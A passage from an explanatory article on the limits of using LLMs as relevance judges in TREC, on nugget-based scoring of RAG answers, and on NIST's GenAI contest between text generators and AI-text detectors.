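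*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) also found LLM judgments unfair to the top systems. It reports a very high rate of false positives, cases where the LLM key showed a statistically significant difference between two systems and the human key did not.

The next year, the RAG track's organizers tried a group of LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of a single judge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that run rankings again agreed well with those from human judgments, but that results on single topics varied more. In its published scores for nDCG over the first 30 results, the same ten runs top both rankings, with the same two in first and second place. Yet 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten runs change order, which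 gives a tau of 0.51. Noise could explain much of this, because the runs in third to ninth place by human judgment are within 0.026 of each other and the assessors covered only 22 topics.

### Mistakes that favor some systems

A lenient judge does little harm if it raises every system's score equally. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of this leniency. They had four small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, grade passages from the 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks. The models graded 45% to 67% of the passages above the human label and only 5% to 12% below it. Their confidence was almost as high for wrong grades as for right ones.

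Some of these errors came from matching words between the query and the passage. When the researchers added the query's text to irrelevant passages, one model gave most of them the top grade, though two of the others were mostly unaffected. Such mistakes would favor systems that retrieve passages repeating the query's words, adding to the bias that Buckley and colleagues found in shallow pools.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for a stronger judge. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), from the University of New Hampshire, tested UMBRELA's prompt on other models. DeepSeek V3 came close to GPT-4o, and smaller models did worse.

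Even a judge that passes such checks has been tested only on the systems that existed at the time. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that the results stop being valid once developers build similar judges into their systems. She compares this with defining the first 20 results of the BM25 formula as the relevant documents, which would give BM25 a perfect score without making it a perfect search engine. She proposes checking the judge against new human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation. That would still require some of the human judging that LLM judges were meant to replace.

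### Dividing the work between people and a model

Soboroff and three colleagues have tested a way to make a small number of human judgments go further. The method of Takehi, Voorhees, Sakai and Soboroff (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, sends assessors the documents on which the model is least certain:

1. The LLM gives every document a probability for each relevance grade. A small gap between the two likeliest grades means that the model is unsure.
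2. An assessor judges the document with the smallest gap.
3. A statistical model compares the assessor's judgments so far with the LLM's probabilities and corrects the probabilities for all the remaining documents.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the budget runs out. The corrected probabilities then decide the grades of the documents that nobody has judged.

The correction matters because an LLM's stated confidence can be wrong. If documents that the LLM rates 90% likely to be relevant are relevant only half the time, the assessor should focus on those. Without the correction, she would focus on the documents rated 50%.

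The researchers simulated this on four TREC collections, with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the LLM. They gave each method a budget and compared its ranking of the systems with the ranking from the full human judgments. The table shows the results when people judged one document in 64. "Pooling" uses only those human judgments, and "LLM only" uses none.

| Collection | Human judgments (approx.) | Tau, pooling | Tau, LLM only | Tau, combined method |
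|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-7 | 1,255 | 0.751 | 0.861 | 0.903 |
| TREC-8 | 1,357 | 0.699 | 0.788 | 0.882 |
| Robust 2004 | 4,866 | 0.756 | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| TREC-COVID | 939 | 0.771 | 0.950 | 0.953 |

On TREC-8, the combined method closed almost half the gap between the LLM's ranking and the full human one. On the last two collections it gained almost nothing, because the LLM alone already came close. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the human judgments. With a different prompt, the LLM alone reached 0.871 on TREC-8 and the combined method reached 0.903. Plain pooling caught up as the budget grew and was slightly ahead on TREC-8 once people judged half the documents.

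A ranking with a good tau could still be seriously wrong about one system. With the original prompt, the LLM alone ranked one of the 131 TREC-8 systems 99 places too low. The combined method reduced the largest such drop to 50 places, which would still badly mislead that system's developers.

The experiment doesn't test circularity, since the systems in these collections date from 1998 to 2020 and none could have used Llama 3.1. The model's training data may also have included some of the judgments, which NIST had published years before. And the method can miss the LLM's high-confidence mistakes, because the correction works on probabilities and can't distinguish a misclassified document from others with the same probabilities. In the example with systems X and Y, if the LLM gave document E a near-zero probability of relevance, E would probably never reach an assessor, and Y would still lose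 to X.

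## Scoring generated answers and claims about what AI can do

A relevance judgment applies to a document, which stays the same whichever system retrieves it. A RAG system writes a new answer each time, and the answer can be wrong even if every document it draws on is relevant. TREC scores generated answers with a method from older tests of summarization. An assessor lists the points a good summary must contain and looks for them in each system's text.

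Soboroff and Awad describe how two TREC tracks applied this method in 2025. The RAG track used a collection of web passages and drew 23 groups, the most of any track that year. RAGTIME drew 20 groups and asked for reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 lists other researchers as the coordinators of both tracks, but Soboroff had a part in the design through a scoring framework published in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024). The paper's thirteen authors include Soboroff and all seven RAGTIME coordinators.

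### Nuggets and citations

The framework measures content in nuggets, the facts or questions that a good answer must cover. Mayfield and colleagues write each nugget as a question with a list of acceptable answers, and link each answer to the documents that state it. If "June" is an acceptable date, the list must also include "26 June" so that a scorer can tell the correct date from a wrong one, such as "12 June".

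They treat nuggets as one assessor's opinion of what is essential, just as TREC treats relevance. If a sentence has a sound citation but matches no nugget, it does not lower the report's score, because another reader might have wanted it. They also want people to write the nuggets, to avoid circularity.

In RAGTIME, assessors worked through each topic in four steps:

1. They judged documents pooled from the search runs and the reports. For each valuable document, they wrote an English sentence to use later in making nuggets.
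2. They checked whether each cited document supported the sentence that cited it.
3. They turned their notes into nuggets, in this case short factual questions grouped under the broader questions that the report had to answer.
4. They matched the report's sentences to the nuggets. A sentence could earn credit only if it cited a relevant document that supported it.

The first two steps require someone who reads the document's language. Three bilingual assessors therefore shared each topic, which roughly tripled the judging and added some disagreement.

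The RAG track matched nuggets to whole answers instead of single sentences and checked the citations separately. An answer could therefore get credit for a nugget even if the sentence containing it had a bad citation.

Language models also helped to prepare that track's test. In their overview of the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues explain that an automated process turned clusters of related queries into 105 requests of two or three sentences each. GPT-4.1 nano then split each request into a list of parts, GPT-4.1 revised the list, and people reviewed and edited it. Human assessors graded a passage by how many parts it covered: 2 for one part, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. If the models left out a part and the reviewers did not notice, passages about that part would get lower grades.

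### What the scores leave out

Suppose an answer has eight sentences, and six of them cite a relevant document that supports them. Each of the six covers at least one nugget, and together they cover five of the topic's ten nuggets. The answer's support score is 6/8, or 0.75, and its nugget recall is 5/10, or 0.5. The table shows how some changes would affect these scores if assessors matched nuggets sentence by sentence, as in RAGTIME.

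| Change to the answer | Support | Nugget recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The sentences are in random order | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One supported sentence is false, because the document it cites is wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The only sentence covering one nugget is true but cites the wrong document | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| The answer has two more supported sentences, which cover no nugget | 0.80 | 0.50 |

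Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that shuffling an answer would not change its score, because TREC does not measure presentation. Assessors also don't check whether a supported sentence is true, or whether some other document would support a sentence with a bad citation. The method therefore catches only some hallucinations, the false or misleading statements that language models make up. Mayfield and colleagues deliberately set the same limit. They assume the documents are truthful and treat fact-checking them as a separate problem.

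Adding sentences with well-cited but unnecessary facts to an answer raises the simple support score. Mayfield and colleagues leave such sentences out of their version of precision, so it would stay at 6/8 in the example.

Their worked example shows how much this can leave out. A reporter asks when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record as the highest-grossing film, and what was done to bring audiences back. The sample report has 16 sentences, but 11 are not counted because they are introductions, summaries, repeated claims or well-cited facts outside the nuggets. The other five all have good citations, so precision is 1.0. But the report covers only three of the five nuggets, so recall is 0.6. It doesn't give the year *Avatar* first took the record or the year it regained it, so the reporter would still have to look up both.

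### Scoring new answers with old judgments

Researchers can score a new search system with old relevance judgments, but a newly generated answer consists of sentences that nobody has judged. Someone must check the citations in each new answer and match the answer to the nuggets. Soboroff and Awad conclude that the current methods take a lot of labor and don't produce reusable test collections.

Mayfield and colleagues chose the question-and-answer format partly so that programs could score later systems. Some researchers now use programs to write the nuggets too. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarize each relevant document and write questions and answers from the summary. Their software then merged duplicates and kept the 20 most important nuggets for each topic.

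They tested these nuggets on RAGTIME and its predecessor. The system rankings from machine-written and human-written nuggets had a Kendall's tau of 0.734, which means they put about 87% of system pairs in the same order. When people had also matched the nuggets to the reports, tau was only 0.505, and about a quarter of the pairs changed order.

Other automatic judges have done better. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites a tau of about 0.8 for LLM checks of citations in the 2024 RAG track. For nugget scoring, it cites values from 0.727 to 0.901, depending on which human scores were the reference. It also describes a judge for a track in which systems write the questions that a careful reader should ask about a news article. This judge's prompt includes 40 sample questions, labeled for how closely they match what the assessor wanted. The judge thus has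 information about the key that the systems lack, which is Soboroff's condition for accepting an LLM-written key.

In 2026, TREC added a track called AutoJudge to compare such judges. Entrants use their judges to score and rank systems based on the answers those systems submitted to other tracks. The organizers then measure how closely each judge's ranking matches the one from human assessments. The coordinators include Clarke and Dietz, who had criticized the evidence for UMBRELA, but not Soboroff.

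Entrants must run their judges before the human assessments exist, so no model can have learned those assessments in training. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and software behind the track. Organizers can use the software to insert misleading passages into documents and test whether they fool a judge. Some of the software's measures focus on the best systems, where Clarke and Dietz had found agreement weakest.

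A pilot used answers from four TREC 2025 tracks, and the 2026 test uses two tracks. According to the TREC Auto-Judge website, the 2026 deadline is October 14 and the human assessments will follow the TREC conference. NIST scheduled the conference for November 16 to 20, so the full comparison could not come before then. Even then, the ceiling on scores will apply to the judges as well.

### Passing as a human writer

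Another NIST program, GenAI, tests how well AI systems can pass as human writers and how well other systems can detect them. Soboroff co-wrote its April 2024 evaluation plans, but not the report on its pilot, *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025).

Systems called generators received a topic and about 25 news articles and wrote a summary of up to 250 words. Systems called discriminators received a mixture of AI and human summaries, without the articles. They scored each summary from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those they judged more likely to be AI-generated. NIST supplied all the AI summaries in the first round, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later rounds also included summaries from the competing generators.

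Although 172 organizations and individuals registered, only six generator teams and eleven discriminator teams took part.

| Discriminator round | Teams | Submissions | AI summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 |
| 3 | 6, plus NIST | 161 | 1,503 | 180 |

The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a discriminator gives a randomly chosen AI summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect discriminator has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

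AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a discriminator gives every AI summary 0.2 and every human summary 0.1. Its AUC is 1, but a user who treated anything below 0.5 as human would mistake every AI summary for a human one. Iyer and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the discriminator's score and the correct answer (1 for AI, 0 for human). A lower Brier score is better. In this example, it would be (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, for the AI summaries and 0.01 for the human ones.

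Results varied widely. In the first round, AUC ranged from about 0.4 to 1. The best submission reached 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against GPT-4. Another submission from the same team gave nearly every summary a score close to zero, and its AUC against GPT-3.5 was 0.48. In the third round, one discriminator reached about 0.997 against 26 generator submissions, with nearly perfect Brier scores. But Iyer and colleagues list 27 pairings in which a discriminator did no better than chance and scored the AI summaries as almost certainly human-written.

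High AUC values became more common in later rounds, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign that discriminators improved. However, the test sets differed, and five of the eleven teams had left by the third round. Some of the gain may have come from the better teams staying.

One generator reduced a discriminator's AUC to 0.008, which means it fooled the discriminator almost every time. Its summaries could still be distinguished from human writing, because reversing the discriminator's scores would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Iyer and colleagues treat being indistinguishable from human writing and fooling the discriminator as different goals for a generator. An AUC near 0.5 means the discriminator can't tell the two groups apart, and a lower AUC means the generator has misled it.

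The contest shows which discriminators can catch which generators on short news summaries. A better discriminator might still catch a generator that beats them all. The discriminators never saw the articles, so a fluent summary full of errors could pass as human. TREC's scoring of RAG answers, by contrast, checks the content against the sources but ignores the quality of the writing.

### Scores above human level

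The pilot report belongs to a NIST series on trustworthy and responsible AI. Soboroff's own article, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, is about what a score can measure, and it neither defines trustworthiness nor offers a test for it. Soboroff does expect LLMs to help search engines find documents that use different words from the query.

A human answer key puts a ceiling on scores, so Soboroff calls the "super-human" performance that developers report on benchmark datasets "actually just measurement error".

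Suppose an assessor labels 100 documents as relevant or not, and she is wrong about 10 of them. A system with perfect judgment would agree with her on only 90. A system that agrees on 95 must share at least five of her mistakes. A system that agrees on 85 could be better or worse than she is, and we can't tell from the score which. It is right about 95 documents if its 15 disagreements include all 10 of her mistakes, but only 75 if they include none.

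"Measurement error" is too strong a term for some of these results. If a second person agrees with the assessor on 80 documents and a system agrees on 85, the system predicts the assessor's labels better than the second person does. That ability is useful for finding what she would want, but it doesn't show that the system judges relevance better than people do.

Soboroff makes an exception for tests whose takers did not write the answer key. A model can outscore most people on a standardized exam because the examiners supplied the answers, not the other candidates. The result shows that the model did better than the candidates, but not that it knows more than the examiners. The exception also covers the GenAI contest, whose key records who or what wrote each summary, so a discriminator could outperform every human reader and still get a perfect score.

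He also includes complex math problems in the exception. A problem with a known answer is like the exam. But a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, needs no answer key, so it can accept a model's proof of a theorem that no person had proved. Such a proof can show performance beyond what people had achieved, and Soboroff's ceiling does not apply to it.

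This means that his claim about "super-human" scores can't be extended to every test of AI. It doesn't contradict his argument, which concerns comparisons with an answer key. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. No rules like those of logic can settle relevance, because whether a document belongs in a report depends on what the report's writer wants to know.
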